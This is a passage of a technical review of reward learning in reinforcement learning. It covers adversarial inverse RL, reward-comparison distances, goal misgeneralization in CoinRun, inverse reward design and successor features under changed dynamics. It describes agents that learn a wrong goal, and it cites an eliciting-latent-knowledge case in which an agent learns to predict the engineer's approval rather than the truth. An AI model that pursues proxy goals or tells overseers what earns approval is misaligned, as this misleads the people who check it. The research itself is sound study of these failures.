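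If the true reward depends on actions, restricting the learned reward to states can itself cause an error. In the example with states X and Y, a state-only learner can explain the expert's choice of action a only by valuing X above Y. After the two actions' destinations are swapped, it chooses action b to reach X and loses the reward for action a.

Restricting the reward to depend only on state can also reduce performance when the dynamics stay the same. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The standard reward for this task penalizes effort, which may account for some of the gap.

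Fu and colleagues also argue that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can be right under all dynamics only if it too depends only on the state. This holds for rewards defined on states and actions, but not for rewards defined on full transitions, which can include potential shaping and still be right under all dynamics.

### Later tests of the method

Other researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's performance. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) reimplemented AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards randomness in the agent's actions. Even after extensive tuning, this version earned at most 1 per cent of the expert's return on three simulated bodies, including the ordinary ant, and 19 per cent on a fourth.

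Their own method learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. It earned 141.1 on the disabled ant, compared with 145.5 for an older maximum-entropy method. The AIRL and true-reward figures in their comparison, 130.3 and 315.5, match those Fu and colleagues obtained in 2017 with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The small differences between the three methods are therefore weak evidence of which learns the best reward.

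The weak results may partly reflect how the agents were trained. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the algorithm used to learn the reward in the first environment and the one used to train a new agent in the second. They tested three changes of maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five cases, agents trained with SAC on rewards learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses only fresh experience, performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

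The 2024 papers explain this differently. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to SAC's bonus for random actions, which can mix the expert's old policy into the learned reward. The later paper attributes it to noisier updates from old experience. It also proves that large environments with random transitions almost always satisfy the rank condition, and concludes that AIRL itself isn't the cause. But that condition doesn't guarantee a correct reward, and transitions in a real maze are far from random because each position leads only to its neighbours. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, and suggest that much of the gap on the disabled ant came from training rather than the state-only restriction.

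### Newer methods and their need for target data

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns rewards without alternating between reward and policy training. The method fits a generative model to the expert's actions, uses it to estimate how action values change as the action changes, and then recovers the reward from those estimates. It is two to three times as fast as the fastest methods it was compared with, and its rewards are as good or better. But it must also estimate an offset for each state, which behaviour in a single environment does not determine.

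In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) learn from several versions of a task. Their method, TraIRL, compresses states into a representation that the versions share and defines the reward on it. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) use two representations, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. The target environment combines dynamics and a goal that appeared separately in training but never together. The reward for a state measures how similar its representations are to those of expert states at the same stage of the task.

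On four simulated bodies, agents trained this way earned 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return, against 50 to 57 per cent for TraIRL. When the dynamics changed but the goal stayed the same, both methods earned 96 to 98 per cent. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to feed people, give them drinks or scratch an itch while avoiding obstacles. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, and the next best method in 31 per cent.

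However, the learner had access to 20 per cent of the states from an expert trajectory in the target environment. The table shows the half-cheetah's return, as a fraction of the expert's, when the learner had access to fewer of these states.

| Method | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive imitation | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Successor feature matching | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
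| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Successor feature matching, which trains the agent to match the expert's successor features without learning an explicit reward, did nearly as well as ConTraIRL when given 20 per cent of the states. Every method failed when given none, and Gui and colleagues say that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work. ConTraIRL also keeps adjusting the reward while the agent trains in the target environment, and it requires labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. Its high scores therefore show that an agent can adapt with some expert help, which is easier than reusing a fixed reward in an environment that no expert has visited.

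The two representations are also not fully separate, because a small network could identify the goal from the dynamics representation 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

### Comparing rewards without training an agent

When a retrained agent does badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed, as the experiments with PPO and SAC show. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, avoid this ambiguity with a distance called EPIC, which compares two rewards directly. It first replaces each reward r with a standard form:

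C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If r includes a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages cancel it, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

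√((1 − ρ)/2)

This distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 if their standard forms are exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) explains that using the correlation is equivalent to rescaling both standard forms to the same size and then measuring the distance between them.

In the example with X and Y, if the learner had stored the shaping for each full transition, its reward would be at an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward. The shaped reward it stored by state and action, with −8 for action a, is at a distance of 0.998 if all combinations of state, action and next state are equally likely. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour before the destinations are swapped, so a test in the training environment would miss an error that EPIC detects.

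Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance between the learned and true rewards puts an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned one, including under new dynamics. In their experiments, this distance also predicted how well retrained agents did in unseen environments. A large distance doesn't prove that transfer will fail, though, since the error may not affect the best policy in the new environment.

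EPIC draws states independently, so its averages include transitions that can't happen. On a 10-by-10 grid where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, at least 95 per cent of pairs of squares can't be single steps. A learned reward has no training data for these jumps, so its values there are arbitrary and can dominate the distance. To address this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that uses the transition law to choose the states in its averages. DARD still cancels shaping but stays closer to transitions like those in the training data.

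This makes DARD more reliable when the dynamics stay the same, but less suitable for judging transfer. If someone opens a door in a wall, a step that was impossible becomes possible, and the reward for that step may then decide which route is best. Wulfe and colleagues recommend their distance for environments whose dynamics won't change much between evaluation and use.

Measuring a learned reward's distance from the true reward, with either EPIC or DARD, requires knowing the true reward, and so does scoring a retrained agent. Researchers can run these checks on benchmarks, but operators who use inverse reinforcement learning because nobody can write down the reward can't run them in deployment.

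The operator can still compare two learned rewards, for example from different experts or training runs. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if two learned rewards are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the true reward. A small distance is less informative because both rewards may contain the same error. Two learners that watch the same walker could both wrongly store 4.5 for the icy route, and the distance between their rewards would be zero.

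## Rewards with missing or entangled features

An agent that correctly observes every reward it earns can still learn the wrong reward weights if, in training, two features always occur together or one never occurs. When a learner instead infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, ambiguity about the rewards often depends on the dynamics.

### A coin that is always at the wall

Suppose an agent plays a video game in which it runs from left to right and earns 10 for collecting a coin. In every training level, the coin lies against the right-hand wall. The agent has one feature for touching the coin and one for touching the wall, and the true weights are (10, 0). Because both features switch on in the same step, regression only reveals that

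w_coin + w_wall = 10

The pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−90, 100) all predict every training reward exactly. Training on more levels from the same generator, or testing the agent on them, doesn't show which pair is right, because the coin is at the wall in those levels too.

Which pair of weights the agent learns depends on the learning rule, the starting weights and the scale of the features. The incremental rule changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so here it always changes both by the same amount. Starting from zero, the weights end at (5, 5), which is also the pair with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector), about 7.1 compared with 10 for the true weights. Starting from (0, 4), they end at (3, 7). If the wall feature has a value of 2 instead of 1, weights that start at zero end at (2, 4), so the agent values the coin alone at 2 and the wall alone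 at 2 × 4 = 8.

In a new level, the coin and the wall are in different places, and the level ends when the agent reaches either. With weights of (5, 5), the agent expects the same reward from each, so it goes to the nearer one. If the coin is two steps away, the wall is five steps away and γ is 0.9, the agent values the coin at 5 × 0.81 = 4.05 and the wall at 2.95, so it collects the coin. If the distances are swapped, it goes to the wall and earns nothing, even though its successor features may be perfect in both cases.

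If the agent still receives rewards, collecting one coin away from the wall resolves the ambiguity, because only (10, 0) fits both kinds of level.

### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They roughly compare having abilities to understanding the dynamics, and having goals to understanding the reward. The reward during training was correct, so checking the game's reward function would not have revealed the problem.

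They also examined the agent's value network, which estimates how good each state is and guides the policy's training. On 950 images from different stages of the game, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The value network had therefore learned something closer to (0, 10) than to (5, 5). The policy had learned yet another goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though the value network's estimates were highest just before the wall.

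In the game *CoinRun*, an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, while a policy that always moved right collected it in 55.5 per cent. They then used their company's proprietary method to let an agent explore 50 test levels without rewards and form two hypotheses, one that rewarded the coin and one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two collected the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels. If each hypothesis gives a reward of 10, the average gives 5 for the coin and 5 for reaching the end, so the agent still has more incentive to collect the coin than if only the end were rewarded. When a person chose the correct hypothesis by comparing two images, the figure rose to 71.7 per cent.

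More varied training also helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Other tasks need more such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. The agents kept going to that corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. A task with keys and chests needed a similar share, and a third task needed only about 1 per cent.

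In the linear example, one separated level was enough because the regression continued until it fitted all the data exactly. Neural network training usually stops before that point. If the best possible score in each level is 1 and the wrong goal fails in 1 per cent of levels, pursuing it lowers the average score by at most 0.01, and training may not eliminate such a small shortfall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train the agent on the levels with the largest regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. They prove that if training brings the largest regret close to its minimum, the agent does nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels. In the maze with the cheese, methods based on this idea worked when only 1 per cent of levels separated the two goals. But regret has to be estimated, and one of these methods did worse than ordinary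 training on the task with keys and chests because its estimates were poor. The approach also requires a correct reward in the rare levels, which are the ones a designer is most likely to overlook.

### Which feature gets the credit

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents learn when several fit their training. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers used some of an agent's choices to give each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted 90 per cent of its remaining choices.

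Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes colour mattered more. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature an agent associates with reward therefore seems to depend on the particular images and network, and is hard to predict.

Brown and Young's model of this process resembles the coin regression. An object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and training moves the weights in a straight line until the goal object reaches a target value. The weights of more salient features change faster. If the wall is twice as salient as the coin, the model gives the coin 2 and the wall 8, the same split as when the wall feature was twice as large. With 57 parameters fitted across 298 agents, the model predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler alternatives the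 researchers tried.

The model also explains why early goals persist. Suppose an agent first learns that touching a wall is worth 10, and later trains on levels where the coin is at the wall. The old weights (0, 10) already predict the new reward, so there is no error to correct and the coin's weight stays at zero. Brown and Young observed this effect. When two training stages shared a feature, their agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and all the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm.

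Entangled features can also be abstract. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to give answers that a human engineer marks as correct. Even if the engineer never makes a mistake during training, the agent may learn to predict the engineer's marks instead of the truth, because both policies earn full reward until the engineer gets something wrong.

### Terrain that training never showed

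A feature that never occurs in training keeps its initial weight, just as an agent that has never fallen on the icy route keeps its initial penalty for falling. An agent that has only driven on dirt and grass may therefore treat lava as harmless. The same can happen when a person writes the reward without thinking of lava.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer chose weights w̃ that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true weights w. The probability of the designer writing w̃ is then

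P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(βw · φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the total of each feature that an agent following w̃ would collect in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. With Bayes' rule, the agent can work backwards to the probability of each possible w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(βw · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(βw · φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written. If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every one of these rewards. The lava weight then affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), so the agent is as uncertain about lava as it was before it read the reward. In the coin levels, the two entries of φ̃ are always equal, so the agent learns about the sum of the two weights but not about how to divide it.

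The agent then needs to act cautiously, because planning with the average weights would ignore the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of likely weights and choose the route with the best worst case. Suppose the sample contains (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10). The coin alone and the wall alone are each worth 0 in the worst case, while a coin at the wall is worth 10 under all three weightings, so the agent prefers places with both features.

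The worst case can be taken over the whole route or separately at each step. If an agent can touch the wall and then collect a coin elsewhere, the whole route is worth 10 under every pair of weights. Step by step, it is worth 0, because the wall is worth 0 under (10, 0) and the coin is worth 0 under (0, 10). The stepwise version therefore gives no credit for a safe hedge. It still worked better in the researchers' tests, because for each type of terrain it needs only one sampled reward that penalises that terrain, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that penalises every type.

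Cautious planning also needs a baseline. If standing still earns zero under every possible reward, the agent will stand still unless moving is better under all of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes comparing each state with a set of baseline features. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best baseline was the average feature totals from training, which makes the agent favour routes like those it already knows.

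The method was tested on grids where a robot had to reach a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. An agent that followed the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious agent avoided it reliably when each terrain had its own feature. In another test, the robot had two sets of sensors that agreed throughout training, like the coin and the wall. On the test map, lava registered as grass on one set and as the target on the other. The cautious agent went to the real target, where both sets agreed.

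In a harder version, the agent saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square and had no feature for lava. Cautious planning still worked well when the reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava squares as target, and the agent had to plan with those labels.

The method has several limits. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold, so the researchers expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. The method also requires solving many planning problems and assumes a simple model of how designers make mistakes. Finally, the true reward must be close to some weighted sum of the features. If the features were just the red, green and blue values of each square's colour, probably no set of weights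 would express the right reward.

### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Suppose a robot gives a plant 0, 1 or 2 litres of water a day. One litre earns a reward of 1, and zero or two earns 0. If the robot's only features are the number of litres and a constant, no weights can express this reward. The linear approximation with the smallest maximum error predicts 0.5 for every amount, so it is always wrong by 0.5.

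Barreto and colleagues extended their guarantee for generalized policy improvement to such cases. If r is the true reward, r̂ is the closest reward that the features can express, and rⱼ is the reward of stored task j, then

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

where ‖ ‖ is the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term is new and measures what the features can't express. The other two are the distance to the nearest stored task and the error in the value estimates, as before. For the plant with γ = 0.9, the first term alone gives 20 × 0.5 = 10. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the guarantee is empty.

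Successor features are averages, so they can't distinguish a robot that gives 1 litre every day from one that gives 0 or 2 litres at random. Both have an expected discounted total of 10 litres, so any weights give them the same value, even though the first robot's true value is 10 and the second's is 0.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, avoid this by predicting how often each feature value will occur instead of its average. They call this prediction ξ, and the value of an action becomes

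Q(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξ(s, a, φ)

where the sum runs over all possible feature values φ and R can be any function of them. For amounts of 0, 1 and 2 litres, the first robot has ξ = (0, 10, 0) and the second has (5, 0, 5). Multiplying by the rewards (0, 1, 0) gives the correct values of 10 and 0. The researchers prove a transfer guarantee without the term for inexpressible rewards, and in their experiments the method outperformed ordinary successor features even when the reward was linear. The drawback is size. Four features with ten possible values each have 10,000 combinations, and ξ needs an entry for every one. Like successor features, ξ also assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

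A more flexible reward also leaves more for the training data to determine. In the coin levels, a linear reward must satisfy w_coin + w_wall = 10. If R can be any function, training determines its value only for the coin and wall together, so the coin alone and the wall alone could each have any value.

Barreto and colleagues also suggest using the rewards of earlier tasks as features instead of designing features by hand. Each successor feature is then an action value for one of those tasks. This works well if the earlier tasks cover what later ones will reward. But if the coin was at the wall in every earlier task, the agent may learn a single feature for the coin and the wall, and no later change to w can separate the two.

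### Separate weights for safety costs

An agent may also need to avoid harm while it pursues a reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, it receives a separate cost signal and must keep the total cost below a budget. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, give the agent two sets of weights on the same successor features, w_r for rewards and w_c for costs. It chooses the action with the highest

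ψ(s, a) · w_r − λ ψ(s, a) · w_c

The number λ sets the weight given to costs. It rises after each episode that exceeds the budget and falls after each one that stays below it.

They tested the method, SafeDSR, in a maze of one to three rooms with areas where every step has a cost of 1. The comparison agent, SafeDQN, learns a single value that already combines λ, rewards and costs. The table shows how often each method reached the goal within the cost budget of 5 during 500,000 steps of training.

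| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR (separate weights) | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN (one combined value) | 8,164 | 98 | 0 |
| Best of eleven other methods | 6,899 | 9 | 0 |

Separate weights hurt performance in the easy maze and helped a lot in the harder ones. However, Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for this problem and used default settings for the eleven other methods. SafeDSR also made ten updates at each training step, while SafeDQN seems to have made one. With more training, SafeDQN did much better in two rooms.

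The researchers then changed where the costs were. An agent trained to walk around a diamond-shaped area had to avoid a larger square instead. After relearning only its reward and cost weights, it soon took paths around the square. In a harder test, they inverted the diamond, so that the agent had to walk through the area it had learned to avoid. It still found acceptable paths. The evidence is mostly drawings of the agent's paths, because the scores aren't comparable when a new cost area can make the task easier or harder. The walls and movements stayed the same throughout, so the tests only cover changes in costs, not in dynamics.

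Retraining the whole agent after the inversion sometimes made it perform worse. Girstl and colleagues suggest that the agent had poor features for the area it used to avoid, so it couldn't tell the states there apart well enough to learn new predictions. Agents whose feature network had first trained on random positions from the whole maze generally improved with full retraining.

Avoidance may not be the whole explanation. In the paper's listed settings, the features stop changing after 50,000 steps, and costs only start to affect the agent's choices after 100,000, so the agent wasn't yet avoiding the costly area when it learned its features. The successor features kept training after that, mostly on recent experience from outside the costly area, so they may have been the weaker part. In either case, correct cost weights are of limited use where the agent's features or predictions are poor.

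### Are explicit weights easier to check?

An operator can check explicit weights for errors directly. If the features are "coin" and "wall", weights of (5, 5) show that the agent values the wall. To learn this from a value network, Langosco and colleagues had to suspect the wall first and then compare hundreds of images. Brown and Young inferred feature values from behaviour alone, but needed 27,600 test episodes per agent.

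The agent can also calculate which errors its training data would not reveal. In the coin levels, adding t to the coin weight and subtracting t from the wall weight changes no prediction. The same change alters a new plan's value by t(ψ_coin − ψ_wall). A plan that reaches a coin two steps away has successor features of 0.81 for the coin and 0 for the wall. If both weights lie between 0 and 10, the plan could be worth from 0 to 8.1. The agent can report this range before it moves, which meets the second requirement of safe transfer for this kind of error. Correcting the error then requires changing two weights instead of retraining a network.

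If the agent always takes the action with the highest ψ · w, the weights also determine what it does, because there is no separate policy network that could learn a different goal. In CoinRun, the policy and the value network had different goals, so correcting the value network alone might not have changed the behaviour. Choosing actions by ψ · w only works if there are few enough to compare. For continuous actions, Girstl and colleagues suggest adding a policy network, which could again learn a different goal.

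An operator can check a reward by reading its weights only if they know what the features mean. Suppose the agent's features are the sum and the difference of "coin" and "wall". The true reward then has weights of (5, 5), because 5(coin + wall) + 5(coin − wall) = 10 × coin. The same weights were an error in the earlier example. SafeDSR learns 128 unnamed features, so an operator can't judge its reward by reading its weights.

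The calculation of undetectable errors fails when a feature is missing. If the agent has a single feature for "end of level", regression gives it a weight of 10 and leaves nothing undetermined. The agent then values a coin in the middle of a level at exactly 0, with no sign of uncertainty. Here, explicit weights could be more misleading than a value network, because the calculation appears to show that the data fully determined the reward.

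Designers can avoid some of these problems by defining the parts of the reward themselves. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) train agents that observe each part of the reward (such as speed or energy use) separately, and let the user choose the weights afterwards. The agent doesn't have to work out how much each part contributed to a single total. In the coin game, even with a separate signal for the coin, the agent would still have to learn what a coin looks like, and it could get that wrong too if every coin it sees is next to a wall.

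## Successor features tested under changed dynamics

New reward weights are easy to test as long as the walls stay where they are. When the dynamics change, the stored predictions themselves become wrong. Researchers have tried this with robots in rebuilt mazes, with slippery floors and with simulated bodies that gain and lose mass, and they often report that knowledge "transfers". That word covers three different results. In the two-corridor maze, after the paths swap, it could mean any of these:

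- **Reuse:** the agent goes the right way on its first trip from the start, before it has practised in the changed maze.
- **Relearning:** the agent goes the wrong way at first, but needs fewer trips to recover than a new agent would.
- **Retention:** the agent still does well when the original paths return, or keeps doing well while the paths keep changing.

An agent can succeed at retention, reuse or fast relearning without succeeding at the others. A saved copy of the old network gives perfect retention but doesn't help in a new maze. An agent with ordinary successor features fails at reuse here because it still assigns left a value of 8.1, though it may relearn quickly. If the first mistake does the most harm, only reuse prevents it.

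### A robot in rebuilt mazes

Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to find a target in small mazes using only camera images, without a map or information about its position. In every maze, the robot lost 0.04 for each step and 0.96 for each collision, and gained 1 for reaching the target. In the first transfer, the researchers added walls. In the second, they rearranged the objects and moved the target from an open area to a hidden corner, so the reward for being in a given place changed along with the layout.

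One neural network turned images into features φ, and another predicted the successor features ψ. For each new maze, the robot started with copies of both networks and kept training them on new experience, along with a new set of reward weights w. It also learned a matrix B that converts the new features back into the old ones:

φ_old ≈ B φ_new

To act in the old maze again, the robot computes its new features, converts them with B, and uses the old ψ and w. This requires someone to tell it which maze it is in.

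The robot learned the new mazes much faster than one that started from scratch, but only about as fast as an ordinary Q-network that also continued from its old training. Separating dynamics from reward therefore gave no clear advantage in relearning, though it did help with retention. The table compares both methods after they returned to the old maze, and includes a planner that knew the true map for reference.

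| Method | First maze: target reached | First maze: average steps | Second maze: target reached | Second maze: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Q-network | 48 of 50 | 15.0 | 4 of 50 | 460.5 |
| Successor features | 50 of 50 | 6.8 | 50 of 50 | 13.8 |
| Planner with the true map | – | 5.6 | – | 10.1 |

The Q-network had no separate storage for its old policy, though. A saved copy of the network would have solved the old maze as well as before, but this approach requires storing a whole network for every maze.

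Zhang and colleagues don't report collisions separately, but collisions can be estimated from the average rewards, because the rest of the reward comes only from step penalties and reaching the target. The retrained Q-network apparently hit nothing in either old maze, but in the second it wandered until time ran out. The robot with successor features had about two collisions per 50 runs in each maze, compared with about one before the transfer. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they show that the agent that reaches its target more often doesn't always do less damage.

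The researchers also moved from a simulated maze to a real one with a different layout, where they trained the robot on depth images recorded in advance. Training in simulation first made learning much faster, but the robot still needed about 60,000 steps, or roughly eight hours of real driving, to perform well. Its early mistakes were harmless because it practised on recorded images, but a robot that learned while driving would make them in the real maze.

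### When only the goal moves

Rebuilding a maze usually changes the best route too, so ψ goes out of date because both the dynamics and the policy have changed. The experiments by Lehnert and colleagues isolate the effect of the policy change, because they moved the goal around a grid whose dynamics stayed the same.

When the start and goal moved by only one square, an agent that kept its old successor features (ψ) and reset only its reward weights recovered much faster than one that reset both. When the goal moved between corners and the agent restarted its exploration each time, its prediction error swung between very low and very high, even though it soon found good routes.

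The cause is the same as in the maze with the door to Z, where a new reward changed the best policy and therefore the correct ψ. A monitor that treats a jump in prediction error as a sign of new dynamics would also raise an alarm when only the goal had moved. The agent observed its true rewards throughout, and the grid contained nothing harmful, so the experiment can't show how much harm an agent would do while relearning.

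### Old predictions as noisy measurements

*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* keeps the old predictions but trusts them less. It models the new successor features as the old ones plus random noise:

ψ_new(s, a) = ψ_old(s, a) + noise

The agent combines old and new data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives more weight to those that are nearby or precise. For each entry of ψ, the estimate and its variance are

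mean = kᵀK⁻¹y, variance = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the measured values, k measures how similar the new point is to each measured one, and K contains the similarities between the measured points, with the noise variance added on its diagonal. The number k₀ is the variance before any data. In the experiments, the noise variance was 0.11 for old measurements and 0.01 for new ones, so a new measurement counts eleven times as much as an old one.

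After the path swap, the old successor features for going left have an entry of 0.81 for room X, but the correct value is 0. If k₀ is 1 and the agent has one old and one new measurement for going left, its estimate falls to about 0.07. If it has only the old measurement, the estimate is still about 0.73. The agent can't measure ψ directly because ψ is a sum over the future, so its "new measurements" are estimates based on what it has seen so far.

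The noise model assumes that errors are independent and typically about 0.3 in size, so it fits some changes better than others. Rerouting a corridor makes the predictions for every square along it wrong in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't cancel the error. Predictions elsewhere in the maze may still be exactly right.

The paper also gives a bound on the loss in the new environment:

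loss ≤ (2φ_max/(1 − γ)) ‖w′ − w‖ + c ‖P′(s, a) − P(s, a)‖ D + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last terms are the same as in Barreto and colleagues' bound for shared dynamics, except that ε now shrinks as the agent collects data. In the middle term, c depends only on γ, and D measures how far apart the value functions are. This term compares the dynamics only for the current state and action, so it leaves out changes at later states. Suppose a hallway leads to the start of the two-corridor maze. The step from the hallway to the start is the same before and after the swap, so the first two terms are zero there. But from the hallway, an agent that keeps its old policy earns 0.73, while the best policy earns 7.29. The inequality behind the middle term is therefore wrong as printed, and the bound is more useful for identifying what affects transfer than as a guarantee.

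In the experiments, each agent received 1,000 observations from the new environment, including true rewards. It used them to update ψ and w, and then the researchers stopped all learning and tested it. This measures relearning on a fixed budget. The Gaussian process did better than ordinary retraining of successor features and better than a linear mapping based on the work of Zhang and colleagues, in all three environments:

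- **A 10-by-10 maze with 25 obstacles in new places.** The agent could walk through the obstacles at a cost of 50, so moving them changed the rewards and not the dynamics.
- **A cart that balances a pole.** The pole grew from 0.5 to 3 metres and the task stayed the same, so this is a real test of changed dynamics.
- **A grid with objects to collect.** The new version added 5 per cent random movement and a square that ended the episode with a penalty of 1, so dynamics and rewards both changed.

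Only the pole experiment isolates the change in dynamics, and it used one source policy and ten runs. The total score included obstacle and other penalties, with no separate count of how often agents incurred them.

The agent acts on the mean and ignores the variance. In the example above, the variance is about 0.10 with only the old measurement and about 0.01 once the agent has a new one, so it could be used to identify predictions that the agent hasn't yet checked in the new environment. But it can't be used to detect that the environment has changed more than the model assumed, because its formula doesn't include the measured values y. With the model's settings fixed, two measurements that contradict each other give the same variance as two that agree.

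### Successor features from images

Learning the features φ and the predictions ψ together from images can produce a network that can't tell any two states apart. The usual training rule moves ψ(s, a) towards φ + γψ(s′, a′). If γ is 0.9, a network that always outputs 0.1 for every feature and 1 for every prediction satisfies this rule perfectly, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training ψ · w to predict long-run value and w to predict the immediate reward. Constant outputs can't do either, because rewards and values differ between states.

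The agents saw images and true rewards, and continued to learn after every change. In one grid, the gap in a wall moved from the bottom to the top while the goal moved to the opposite corner, so the test changed dynamics and reward together. When the researchers erased the agent's stored experience at each switch, the new method learned at least as well as the alternatives. When they kept that experience and the agent saw only part of the grid, the new method performed about as well as the others.

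A cleaner test used a three-dimensional environment with four rooms. The rewards stayed the same, but the floor became slippery in two of the rooms, so a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent had chosen. The new method learned much better than a version that combined three training objectives. This compares two ways of training successor features, so it doesn't show whether separating dynamics from reward helped. In another test, the floor was slippery from the start and the rewards swapped between the first task and the second. At slip probabilities of 0.3 and above, every successor-feature method except the new one failed to learn the second task well.

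In the largest change, an agent that had learned to run as a half-cheetah had to run as a walker, a different simulated body. The new method again earned more reward than the others after 2 million frames of training on each body. But it had also earned more on the half-cheetah, before there was anything to transfer, so some of its lead may come from better learning in general.

None of these tests counted harmful events or checked whether the agent could detect that its predictions had failed. But the researchers mention the risk that an agent that keeps adapting could spread errors widely before anyone notices them.

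### Floors and bodies that keep changing

In most of these experiments, the environment changes once or switches between a few versions. Chua and colleagues (2026) instead let the dynamics drift. In the four rooms, the probability of slipping rose and fell between 0 and 0.45, and the rewards of two boxes swapped between tasks. In a second set of experiments, four simulated bodies had to walk or run forward. Their mass changed every ten episodes, but the reward stayed the same. The agents could not directly observe the slip probability or the mass.

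An agent that adapts quickly to a heavy body may forget how to move a light one. To limit this, the method keeps several copies of the parameters of ψ and lets them change at different speeds. The design comes from a model of memory in synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and works like a row of water tanks joined by pipes. The agent acts with the first copy, u₁, and trains it on new experience. After each training step, neighbouring copies move towards each other:

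uₖ ← uₖ + (1/Cₖ)[gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)]

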